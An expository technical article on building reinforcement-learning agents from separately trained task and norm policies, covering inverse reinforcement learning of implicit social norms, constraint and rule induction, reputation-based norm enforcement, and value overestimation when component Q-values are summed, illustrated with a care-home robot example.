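# Combining separately trained ethical policies into one agent that follows implicit social norms

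## What it means to build one agent from several ethical policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Most trained agents have a single policy, but engineers can also build an agent from several component policies, each trained separately for one objective, such as a job, a social norm, a moral theory, or the interests of one party. The resulting agent is called the composed agent. Its component policies will sometimes select different actions, and the arbiter is whatever part of the agent turns their outputs into one action.

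A care home shows why someone would want such a design. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new member of staff who has to work out on the first day where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has a list of these rules, so the newcomer learns them by watching and from a few reprimands. A care robot in the same common room has to learn them too, while doing a job, such as bringing meals, for which its makers give it an explicit reward. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research and Carnegie Mellon University, starts from this situation, in which the agent can observe how members of a society behave but has no access to the constraints behind their behaviour.

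### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for its next step, r₁ the reward for the one after, and so on.

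A version of the meal round needs only two states, the kitchen and the lounge. In the kitchen, tray in hand, the robot has two actions. It can cut across in front of the television and deliver the meal hot, for a reward of 12, or go round the back and deliver it lukewarm, for a reward of 3. Either way it ends up in the lounge, where its only action is to return for the next tray, for a reward of 0. Each action here always has the same outcome, though an MDP allows for chance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, shows an MDP in which an action moves the agent to a new state 5% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. In this example γ is 0.5, which makes the robot discount future rewards heavily but keeps the arithmetic short.

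Suppose the robot's policy is always to cut across. The value of being in the kitchen is then 12 plus half the value of being in the lounge, and the lounge's value is half the kitchen's. Solving these two equations gives 16 for the kitchen and 8 for the lounge. Under the policy of always going round, the same calculation gives 4 for the kitchen and 2 for the lounge.

A Q-value is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state and then following a stated policy. If the robot will always cut across afterwards, cutting across now has a Q-value of 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 16, and going round now has a Q-value of 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. If it will go round on every later trip, going round now has a Q-value of only 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The Q-value of going round changes because the policy that follows is different. An agent that maximises reward picks the action with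 the highest Q-value, so this robot will block the television at every meal.

A multi-objective MDP is an MDP whose reward is a vector, with one number per objective. We can add a second number to the meal round that is −6 for crossing in front of the television and 0 for everything else. Starting from the kitchen, always cutting across is then worth (16, −8), and always going round is worth (4, 0). One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Neither of these policies dominates the other, so the model alone no longer determines which is best, and somebody has to choose. Noothigattu and colleagues study a version in which the agent never sees one component of the vector and instead sees demonstrations by people who respect that objective.

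An alternative to combining several policies is to settle the trade-off at the start and write a single reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) criticises the way this is usually done. An engineer invents bonuses and penalties, trains the agent, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Much better policies may exist that the engineer never tried. The engineer also has to decide how much a flood matters against a shortage of irrigation water, which is a decision for a government. If people later change their minds about the trade-off, an agent with one blended reward needs retraining, whereas an agent with a stock of policies for different trade-offs can switch between them.

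### What a norm is, and how much of it is on paper

The −6 in the example was made up. In a real care home, a person or a system would first have to discover that there is a rule about the television.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as the rules of a group that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. It notes that a rule can shape behaviour without anyone codifying it. Li and colleagues use a narrower definition that a programmer can implement, in which a norm is a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. The robot can cross in front of the television and still deliver the meal, but people's objections are evidence that the move was impermissible.

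An agent that learns norms by watching people can adopt habits that nobody enforces and miss norms that people take care to avoid triggering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives brushing one's teeth in the morning as an example of a habit that is not a norm, because people do it whether or not they expect others to. It also describes the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. Ik men hunted alone so that nobody could call on them to share the catch. The norm of sharing was in force and explains the solitary hunting, but an observer would have seen very little sharing.

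Alcaraz divides the norms that an artificial agent will meet into legal norms (such as traffic law), social norms (queuing) and ethical norms (fairness in automated decisions). Legal norms are the most fully written down. A legislature or a court announces them and can change them on a known date. Social norms mostly have no text and no author. Valentini (2024), in *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, lists waiting in line for a British bus and tipping in restaurants as informal norms, alongside the formal norms of law. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI and democracy, which builds on a theory by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, explains how a newcomer can learn norms that have no author. Where no identifiable institution says what counts as wrong, the newcomer has to observe which acts people avoid or punish, or ask members of the group. The essay adds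 that law also depends on unwritten norms, since a statute has no effect if the police will not arrest and judges will not rule.

Moral norms are harder to place on this scale. Some are written down, but that is not what gives them their force. Gaus (2014) reviews *Explaining Norms*, a book by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, which proposes that people justify social norms, but not moral norms, at least partly by what those around them do. Oxford dons, for example, pass the port to the left because that is the done thing at Oxford. Gaus doubts that the division is so clean, because some norms of justice, such as respect for property, may bind only while enough other people follow them. If the book is even roughly right, though, observed behaviour is better evidence for social norms than for moral ones. A builder who wants moral considerations in the agent may have to supply a moral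 theory directly and train a component policy on it.

An implicit norm is a social expectation that nobody gives the agent as a rule and that it must infer from behaviour, sanctions or judgements. Designers cannot realistically write down all such expectations in advance. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that almost every act falls under some norm, that norms differ between groups, and that they can shift within a single episode of repeated interaction. Sanctions also give the agent little information, because people who go quiet, keep their distance or stop cooperating seldom say which rule was broken. A resident who glares at the robot may object to its route, its speed or the time of day.

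### From norms to a composed agent

Engineers build the agent in four stages. First, they extract the norms from evidence, often with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Second, they train a component policy for each objective. Third, they combine the components under an arbiter. Finally, they test the combined agent, including in situations where the components disagree.

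Alcaraz compares the combined agent to Pinocchio and Jiminy Cricket, with the puppet pursuing whatever brings reward and the cricket supplying the norms. An agent can also have more than two components. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) sketch an agent that first filters out actions forbidden by hard rules and then chooses, according to context, between a policy trained for good character and a policy trained for good outcomes. They present it as a conceptual framework and report no experiments.

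Objectives can come together earlier than this, and Noothigattu and colleagues distinguish three places where it can happen.

If the care home's engineers merge data, they train a policy on the meal reward alone, record many of its trips, and mix those recordings with recordings of staff who respect the norms. They then infer one reward function from the mixture and train one policy on it. If they merge rewards, they infer a norm reward from the staff's behaviour, combine it with the meal reward, and again train a single policy. If they merge policies, they train one policy on the meal reward and another on the norm reward, keep both, and let an arbiter choose between them while the robot works. An arbiter is called an orchestrator if it gives control to one policy at each step and learns which to pick. Noothigattu and colleagues built an orchestrator and tested it on the video game Pac-Man,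 where the agent had to infer a norm against eating ghosts.

All of these routes involve a trade-off weight between 0 and 1, usually written λ, that sets how much the learned norm counts relative to the task reward. Where the weight acts depends on whether the data, rewards or policies are merged, but it has to be chosen in every case.

### Why merge policies

An obvious objection to this arrangement, raised in the 2018 paper, is that the component that has learned to respect the norms is the safer of the two, so it should act all the time.

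One reason to combine a policy learned from demonstrations with one learned from reward is that demonstrators may be good at showing what not to do but poor at showing how to earn reward. The care home's staff know not to stand in front of the television, but nobody has asked them to find the fastest meal round. The agent may also find ways of mixing the two policies that no demonstrator thought of, and so earn more reward than any human example did while still following the norms. Some situations have no demonstrations because they are dangerous, hard to model, or too mundane for human examples to be worth collecting. There, the agent can still use what it learned from reward. The combination is also transparent, because one can see which policy is acting at every moment.

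Only the last of these is a reason to merge policies in particular. The others are reasons to keep a task reward alongside the demonstrations, and they apply equally to a single policy trained on the combined reward. Noothigattu and colleagues seem to agree, since they combine at the policy stage for interpretability. Their shorter paper, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), also describes the visible switch between policies as an important property of the method.

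After a complaint, the care home could check the log and find that the meal policy was in control when the robot crossed the room. This is useful, but it doesn't explain why the meal policy chose that route, and the 2018 paper concedes that the component policies may not be interpretable themselves. A single agent can also provide explanations if it keeps a separate value estimate for each objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot of this kind that has smashed a vase. Its owner can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute the estimate or the priorities.

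Switching also has a drawback, because an orchestrator can choose only among the actions that its components propose. Suppose the robot could compromise by waiting for the advertisements and then cutting across. A meal policy rewarded for speed will not wait, and a norm policy with no reward for speed will go round. A policy trained on both rewards together could learn the compromise.

### Incomparable scales

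Adding the meal reward to the norm reward assumes that a point of hot food and a point of spoiled television are worth the same. Two reward functions have incomparable scales when they have no common unit, so their sum has no fixed meaning. The meal round shows what happens if somebody doubles the norm reward from −6 to −12 for each crossing.

| Policy | Meal value | Norm value | Sum | Sum with norm reward doubled |
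|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut across | 16 | −8 | 8 | 0 |
| Always go round | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The robot cuts across with the original numbers and goes round with the doubled ones. A person who cares only about the norm goes round in either case, so nobody can tell from that person's demonstrations whether the right figure is −6 or −12. The same problem arises when the second reward belongs to a resident instead of a norm, because a resident who states the same wishes in numbers twice as large gets twice the influence over the sum.

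Ghasemi and Crowley point out that moral objectives typically lack a common cardinal scale, so any composite reward depends on the units used for each objective. The 2018 team ran into this problem. The norm weights they inferred were in the thousandths, so they scaled them up before use until their total size was similar to that of the game's own reward weights. This is a sensible convention, but the choice of scale also sets how much the norm matters, and the demonstrations did not determine that scale.

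Training the policies separately does not stop the choice of reward units from affecting the combined agent. Doubling a reward does not change which policy is best for that reward alone, but the 2018 orchestrator learns which policy to put in charge from a weighted sum of the two rewards, which depends on their scales. If the meal value has weight 1 − λ and the norm value has weight λ, then with the original numbers, always going round the television becomes the better policy once λ passes 0.6. Doubling the norm reward lowers that threshold to about 0.43. Giving both objectives equal weight (λ = 0.5) therefore favours crossing in front of the television with the original numbers and going round it after the doubling.

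## Learning norms that nobody wrote down

A newcomer to the care home could find out about the television by watching the staff, asking them, reading old complaints, or walking in front of the screen and seeing what happens. Alcaraz reviews fifteen years of methods for finding norms automatically, and they draw on much the same sources. Watching is the safest but a poor way to discover prohibitions, because there are no violations to observe when everybody obeys a rule. Trial and error exposes prohibitions, but the learner has to break them several times. Asking is also fairly safe, though Alcaraz judges it the hardest method to build. Other methods extract norms from documents, which works better on laws and contracts than on forum discussions. None of the methods in the review used audio or video, although a care robot would probably get most of its evidence that way.

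Watching people also doesn't show whose norm they are following. A nurse who always goes round the back may be following the home's rule or a personal one, and some of the methods cannot distinguish the two.

### Reward weights

Noothigattu and colleagues used the linear version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an engineer first chooses some features. A feature is a number that describes one step of behaviour. The meal round could have two features: "hot" is 1 when a meal arrives hot, and "block" is 1 when someone carries a meal in front of the television. The method assumes that the reward for a step is w₁ × hot + w₂ × block, and it finds the weights w₁ and w₂.

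A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. With γ = 0.5 and a delivery at every second step, staff who always cut across collect 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3 of each feature, and staff who always go round collect 0. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Always cutting across therefore has a value of 4/3 × (w₁ + w₂), and always going round has a value of 0.

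The algorithm picks initial weights, trains a policy on them, compares that policy's feature expectations with the staff's, then adjusts the weights and retrains until the two match.

In this example, many weights make the staff's behaviour optimal, because w₁ + w₂ only has to be zero or less. If a hot meal is worth 9 points more than a lukewarm one, as in the original meal reward, then any penalty of 9 or more for blocking the television explains what the staff do. So do weights of −5 and 0, which describe people who dislike hot food and do not care about the television. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, as Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. The behaviour does not determine the scale of the weights either, just as watching the meal round could not distinguish a norm reward of −6 from one of −12.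 When Noothigattu and colleagues ran IRL on games played by a score-maximising Pac-Man agent, it returned weights that ranked eating a ghost above winning, the reverse of the real scoring, but led to almost the same play.

Recordings made while the television is off would resolve the ambiguity, because staff who cut across then evidently don't mind doing so with hot food. More recordings of the same trips would not help. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that the ambiguity is harmless as long as every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use, but becomes a problem when engineers take the learned reward to a new environment. A robot that had learned to avoid cutting across only when carrying hot food would behave correctly on the meal round, but it would block the television if sent across the lounge with an empty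 tray.

Maximum entropy IRL, a common remedy, picks out one answer by assuming that people choose better paths more often but not always. The probability of a path is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. This allows for occasional mistakes and fixes the scale, but it doesn't solve the problem of incomparable scales. Suppose staff choose between the two routes on a single trip. If they go round 95% of the time, going round must be worth ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 points more than cutting across, and if they go round 99% of the time, it must be worth 4.6 points more. The number measures how consistent the staff are, so a trivial rule that everyone remembers would get a larger weight than a serious one that tired people sometimes forget.

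Reward weights are easy to inspect. An engineer who finds a large weight on carrying the tray in the left hand can recognise this as a habit and remove the weight. But the method cannot learn norms about anything the engineer left out of the features. It also handles disagreement badly. If half the staff go round and half cut across, the best-fitting reward rates the two routes as equally good, although none of the staff think so. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest keeping each person's demonstrations separate, but leave this to future work. Their algorithm also returns several candidate sets of weights, and a designer has to pick one after looking at the resulting policies.

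### Networks in place of features

In a larger environment, nobody can list all the features that might matter. Adversarial methods avoid the list by comparing the demonstrators' occupancy measure with the agent's. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted, and it determines the policy's expected reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the approach as a game in which a discriminator learns to tell the demonstrators' state-action pairs from the agent's, while the agent learns to behave so that the discriminator fails. The agent can learn this by acting in the environment, so the engineer does not need to know the transition probabilities, as they would for maximum entropy IRL.

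Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied this to norms. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action a in a state s came from a demonstrator as eᶠ / (eᶠ + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent would take that action and f is the output of a neural network. If demonstrators take an action more often than the agent does, training pushes f up for that action. The network's output then serves as the norm reward, and the agent maximises the sum over time of

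λ(f − log π) + (1 − λ)r₀,

where r₀ is the ordinary task reward and λ is the trade-off weight. The term −log π rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied.

Peschl tested the method in a small grid representing a burning warehouse. The agent earned its task reward by standing on a particular tile, while lost workers wandered around needing rescue. In ten demonstrations, people headed for the workers and ignored the tile. After a million steps of training with λ = 0.1, the agent rescued workers and still spent time on its tile. Peschl calls these results preliminary, but they do show that demonstrators need not know how to do the agent's job.

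More recent work applies deep IRL to robots that move among people. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a network to turn images and recorded trajectories into a map of rewards for the robot's surroundings, instead of relying on the hand-designed features used in earlier work. A person could see from such a map that the reward is low in front of the television, but not whether the network was responding to the screen, the chairs or the carpet.

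Demonstrators' habits are a bigger problem here than with hand-picked features. The discriminator improves by exploiting any regular difference between demonstrators and agent, so a habit raises f just as a norm does, and there is no list of weights where someone could spot it. Peschl also assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent with each other and warned that conflicting norms would make the learned reward inaccurate. MORAL, a later method, addresses this by learning a separate reward from each group of demonstrators.

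### Constraints and rules

An engineer who already knows the task reward only needs to learn the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes IRL, which looks for the reward behind unconstrained behaviour, from inverse constraint learning, which takes the reward as given and looks for the constraint that the demonstrators were respecting. Inverse constraint learning starts with a guess at the constraint and trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under that guess. It then revises the guess to best separate the states this policy visits from those the demonstrators visit, and repeats both steps. For example, if the staff pass up reward by walking the long way round, the shorter route must violate a constraint.

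A hard constraint has no units, so it avoids the problem of incomparable scales. But the robot can never trade the constraint off against anything else, and would go round the television even if a resident were choking.

Shah and colleagues infer constraints from the behaviour of people who want different things. They generated 20 paths across a 6 × 6 grid, ten from simulated walkers who liked grass and ten from walkers who liked rocks. Neither group could enter water. The algorithm received the paths without labels. It estimated which type of walker had produced each path, fitted reward weights for each type, and then marked a cell as forbidden only if doing so made the observed paths sufficiently more probable.

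The last step can turn a habit into a rule. Suppose three routes through the lounge are equally good and the staff use only two of them. With all three allowed, each observed trip has a probability of 1/3. Forbidding the unused route raises the probability to 1/2, a gain of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 in log-likelihood per trip. With a threshold of 0.05, one of the settings Shah and colleagues tried, the algorithm will forbid the third route. The gain is the same whether the staff avoid that route because residents object or because they have never thought of using it. In the grid experiment, the algorithm found the water but also forbade several ordinary cells that no walker had happened to visit. A higher threshold reduced these errors, but one that is too high misses real constraints.

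On a 5 × 5 grid, the method's mean squared error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all demonstrators are alike. Most of this improvement seems to come from something other than separating the two groups of demonstrators. When Shah and colleagues made their own method treat everyone as one type, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between runs.

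The algorithm can therefore handle disagreement about preferences, provided that someone specifies how many types of people there are, but it can't handle disagreement about the norm. It considers only cells that nobody entered, so if one careless nurse crosses in front of the television once, it can't learn the rule against doing so. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the shortage of data by having the algorithm help choose which demonstrations it gets, and reports tests on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. This should leave fewer places unvisited by accident, but the method still relies on demonstrators who nearly always behave well.

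*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) allows for violations. Its agents start with a list of possible rules, each with a probability, and update the probabilities as they watch others. The rules include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once pollution passes 30%. Suppose the robot gives the television rule an initial probability of 5%, and expects people to go round 95% of the time if the rule exists and 20% of the time if it does not. After the robot sees three people go round, the probability is 85%. If a fourth person then cuts across, it falls to 26%, and if three more go round, it rises to 97%.

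This approach separates shared norms from individual desires by assuming that everyone is subject to the same norms but wants different things. It then treats restraint that goes against each person's own interest as evidence of a norm. The approach needed orders of magnitude less experience than learning from sanctions by trial and error, and people can read the rules it produces. However, the designer has to supply the language the agent uses to express rules, and a habit that goes against people's interests will still look like a norm. The agents also assume that everyone they watch already knows the rules. This is false in a group of learners, who may mistake each other's guesses for established practice.

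### Sanctions and failures

Sanctions should help separate norms from habits, because people rarely reprimand someone for departing from a habit. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a classifier, a network that predicts whether its group would disapprove of another agent's behavior. Agents expressed disapproval by zapping each other with a beam, and every agent received a record of all the zaps. When an agent was close enough to zap another and did not, the classifier counted this as approval. Each agent received a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty for zapping when it did not.

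In one of the two test games, berries grow faster if everyone plants the same colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more overall, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. Some of these groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Early random behaviour had favoured blue, the classifiers learned to classify planting it as approved, and punishments then maintained the norm. A robot that joined such a group would correctly learn a bad norm.

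The agents had other reasons to zap, such as driving a rival away from a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that some classifiers first learned simply to zap competitors. They compare this to a car horn, which people use both to reprimand and to warn of danger. An agent that learns from sanctions can thus mistake hostility for disapproval, much as one that learns from demonstrations can mistake habit for obligation.

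Two variations show how much the method depends on its data. In the first, each classifier learned only from the zaps that its own agent had witnessed, and the groups did better than groups with no classifier but worse than those with public records. Language models also have trouble learning from other agents' sanctions. In tests by Li and colleagues, models learned from their own sanctions but hardly at all from anyone else's, and the best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. In the second variation, the classifiers kept learning throughout training instead of stopping early, and the group's earnings rose and then collapsed. One possible reason is that successful punishment removes the behaviour, which leaves the classifier with no examples of it to train on.

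When nobody issues sanctions, failed interactions can provide a similar contrast. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 people who played a game in pairs. One player controlled a car and the other a pedestrian, and both wanted to cross first. Players lost points for changing speed and gained 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the driver lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150. The researchers sorted the encounters by the pair's combined score and looked for what distinguished the high-scoring ones.

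They found three principles. In successful encounters, it became clear early who would go first. The researchers measured this by the uncertainty of a network that predicted the outcome from moment to moment. The players' attitudes were also complementary, with one claiming priority while the other yielded. On a scale where 0° is purely selfish and 90° purely altruistic, their angles quickly came to add up to about 90°. Finally, players respected advantages, so whoever started closer or faster tended to go first. From equal positions, the car usually went first.

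The researchers then put these principles into the prompts of five language models, most of them lighter versions such as GPT-5.4-Mini. Without the principles, three of the models had a higher predicted risk of collision than human players, with no benefit in return. Adding the principles brought their risk below that of humans, and they went first about as often as humans did. Telling the models only to avoid risk had made them too cautious. In live play against people, a small model trained to follow the principles scored nearly four times as much as the baseline and 43% more than pairs of humans.

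These principles are easy to inspect because each has a definition and a number. It is less clear whether they are norms. Yang and colleagues selected principles that earned points under their own scoring rule, and did not test whether players thought a driver who broke the pattern had done something wrong. The principles may only be good tactics for a coordination game. This may not matter much for a robot that has to get through a doorway, but evidence that a principle works is not enough for a component policy meant to represent people's moral expectations.

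### Combining written rules with learned norms

The methods so far treat everything they learn alike. An agent trained on recordings of drivers may give the same importance to smooth acceleration as to stopping at a junction. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) separates written rules on safety and law from unwritten social norms. The written rules determine which actions the agent may take, and if it selects a forbidden one, the system substitutes the nearest permitted action. For the unwritten norms, a model trained on data predicts which actions people would find acceptable. The agent may take other actions, but it loses reputation if it does.

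Reputation, w, is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the system measures how far the agent's chosen action is from what the rules allow and from what the learned norms allow, and turns the worse of the two into an alignment score δ. The score is 1 for full compliance and falls to 0 at a distance τ, which the designer sets. The new reputation is the smaller of δ and

w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001.

A violation therefore lowers the reputation immediately, and good behaviour restores it slowly at first and then faster. A smaller α makes this recovery slower. The system multiplies positive task rewards by w and negative ones by 2 − w, so an agent with a low reputation receives smaller rewards and larger penalties.

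In a grid world with a lawn that people avoid walking on, Varys and colleagues compared three routes to a goal worth 100 points.

| α | Steps to regain full reputation | Route with most lawn | Route with some lawn | Route with no lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

As α falls, the best route changes from the one with the worst trespass to the one with the milder trespass, and finally to the lawful one. The value of the lawful route never changes, so a designer can keep lowering α until that route is best. Because reputation multiplies the task reward, doubling that reward doesn't change the outcome, and nobody has to express the norm in points. The trade-off remains, but it now lies in choosing how long to hold a violation against the agent.

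The second experiment used a traffic simulator where the agent had to cross a junction. The written rules covered priority and a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the learned norms covered how people speed up and slow down. With α = 0.1, which means 45 steps to recover, the agent took about 225 time steps to cross, compared with 217 to 225 for the human drivers. Its speed stayed within 0.8 km/h of theirs on average, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). With the written rules alone, the agent finished in about 150 steps by accelerating aggressively. With the learned norms alone, it finished in about 160 steps, copied the drivers' occasional speeding and drove through the junction without stopping.

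The two ablations make a good case for keeping both kinds of norm. The match with human driving is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "human" drivers were simulated and the agent had to resemble the same data that had defined its norms. The result shows that the system enforces what it has learned, but not that it has learned norms. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot distinguish antisocial but legal behaviour from social behaviour. The written rules filter out bad habits such as speeding, but the system would allow tailgating if the drivers did it and no rule forbade it. The learned model is also a neural network, so it can't be inspected as the written rules can.

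### Exceptions as arguments

People who know a norm usually know its exceptions. The robot should not cross in front of the television unless an alarm is ringing, and the alarm is no excuse if it is only a drill. Alcaraz represents this as a graph in which arguments attack one another. "An alarm is ringing" attacks the norm, and "it is a drill" attacks the alarm argument. To decide a case, one keeps the arguments that apply, accepts those that nothing attacks, rejects whatever they attack, and repeats. During a drill, this procedure rejects the alarm argument, so the norm still applies.

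Alcaraz's algorithm, ARIA, builds such graphs from examples of decisions. Each possible fact about a case becomes an argument. The search starts with only the decision and adds one attack at a time, ranking graphs first by how few wrong predictions they make and then by how few attacks they contain. ARIA finds only the exceptions to a norm, so the norm itself has to come from one of the other methods.

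Alcaraz compared three variants of ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that gives no such explanation. Across six public datasets, the variants averaged 91.5%, 91.1% and 91.4% accuracy. The support vector machine averaged 89.5%, which was lower only because it scored 57.8% on a heart disease dataset. On the other five, it averaged about 96%, compared with about 94% for the basic version of ARIA. Readable graphs therefore seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. But the datasets cover subjects such as medical diagnoses, wine and votes in Congress, so they are a weak test of learning norms.

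A seventh dataset, which is closer to the subject, contains 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Two variants of ARIA each predicted 98.4% of the test decisions correctly. In one case, the car could spare two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally, and both variants predicted that the two would be spared. The basic variant's explanation was that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same on both sides. The other variant also lets arguments support each other, and its explanation included only the legal crossing, which nothing in its graph could override.

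So the ambiguity of IRL returns, because two different accounts of the exceptions fit the same decisions equally well. Conflicting or mistaken decisions also remain a problem, since a graph gives one answer for each set of facts and can match only one of two people who disagree. A coincidence in the data can also be recorded in the graph as a reason. But a resident or a nurse can read these graphs and object to a particular attack. They could also settle which of the two Moral Machine graphs is right by deciding one more case, in which the people crossing illegally include more children.

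## Training component policies whose values still hold after they are combined

Once engineers have inferred a norm reward, they can train the norm policy and the task policy separately. Each run produces Q-values that are correct only if the agent keeps following the policy trained in that run. A composed agent may take its next action from a different policy, so these Q-values can be badly wrong for it even if each training run succeeded.

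The error matters whenever an arbiter compares or adds the components' values. The simplest design of this kind is Q-decomposition, which Russell and Zimdars introduced in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Each component has its own reward function and gives the arbiter a Q-value for every available action. The arbiter adds the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. Unlike an orchestrator, the arbiter can therefore choose a compromise that is every component's second choice.

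### Why the sum comes out too high

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for training a single policy, moves the Q-value of action a in state s towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This is right for an agent that will take its own best action next. Suppose two components learn this way from rewards r₁ and r₂. Averaged over the possible next states, the sum of their values is

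Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) = r₁ + r₂ + γ[max Q₁(s′, a′) + max Q₂(s′, a′)].

But the composed agent can take only one action in s′, so the bracket should contain the maximum of the sum, max[Q₁(s′, a′) + Q₂(s′, a′)]. The sum of the maxima is always at least as large. If one action is worth 5 to the first component and 0 to the second, and the other is worth 0 and 5, the maxima add up to 10, but each action is worth only 5 in total. The two expressions are equal only when a single action is best for both components. More generally, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum of separately optimal Q-values is always at least as high as the true optimum for the weighted reward.

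The overestimate doesn't affect the robot's choice if it is the same for every action. In the original meal round, with γ = 0.5 and −6 for each crossing, the separately trained values add up to 16 − 6 = 10 for cutting across and 7 + 0 = 7 for going round. The correct figures are 8 and 5. Both routes lead to the lounge, so both sums are too high by 2 and the robot still picks the right route. The robot can choose the wrong action when some actions lead to states where the components disagree more than elsewhere, because the values of those states are overestimated more.

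### Attractors

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this error paralyses the agent. There are two goals, each with its own component, which the paper calls an advisor. Suppose each goal is worth 1, reaching either one ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Going for a goal is worth 1 to one component and 0 to the other, so the sum is 1. Waiting for a step is worth 0.9 to each component, because each component's Q-value assumes that the agent will go to that component's goal next. The sum is 1.8, although waiting can really be worth at most 0.9. The agent therefore waits, which leaves it in the same state, so it keeps waiting and never reaches either goal.

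Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, defined as a state where the highest summed value of any action is less than γ times the sum of the components' separate maxima (here, 1 is less than 1.8). With two equal goals, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5. Breaking ties at random would not solve the problem, because the agent can also get stuck when the goals are unequal. If the second goal were worth 1.2, waiting would score 1.98 and the agent would still wait.

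A norm can have the same effect. Suppose the care robot can also wait in the kitchen for no reward, γ is 0.9, and each crossing in front of the television now has a norm reward of −8.

| Action in the kitchen | Meal component, trained alone | Norm component, trained alone | Sum | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 63.2 | −8 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| Go round | 54.2 | 0 | 54.2 | 20.1 |
| Wait | 56.8 | 0 | 56.8 | 18.9 |

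The robot waits in the kitchen with the tray, although waiting is the worst of the three actions. The meal component calculates the value of waiting as if the robot will cut across on every later trip, while the norm component calculates it as if the robot never will. Even with a stronger norm penalty of 20, when the robot ought to go round, the sums stay at 54.2 for going round and 56.8 for waiting, so it still waits.

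The agent can get stuck even without an explicit option to wait. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with a wall to its south and a piece of fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one piece takes it further from the other two. With γ = 0.9, a move towards any of them scores γ + 2γ³ ≈ 2.36, while bumping into the wall scores 3γ² = 2.43, so the agent keeps bumping into it.

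### Valuing the policy that will actually run

If all the components evaluate the same policy, their values add up exactly to that policy's total value. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training robots, uses this to split the value of a single policy into one Q-value for each part of its reward. The sums above fail because each component's values are calculated for different future actions.

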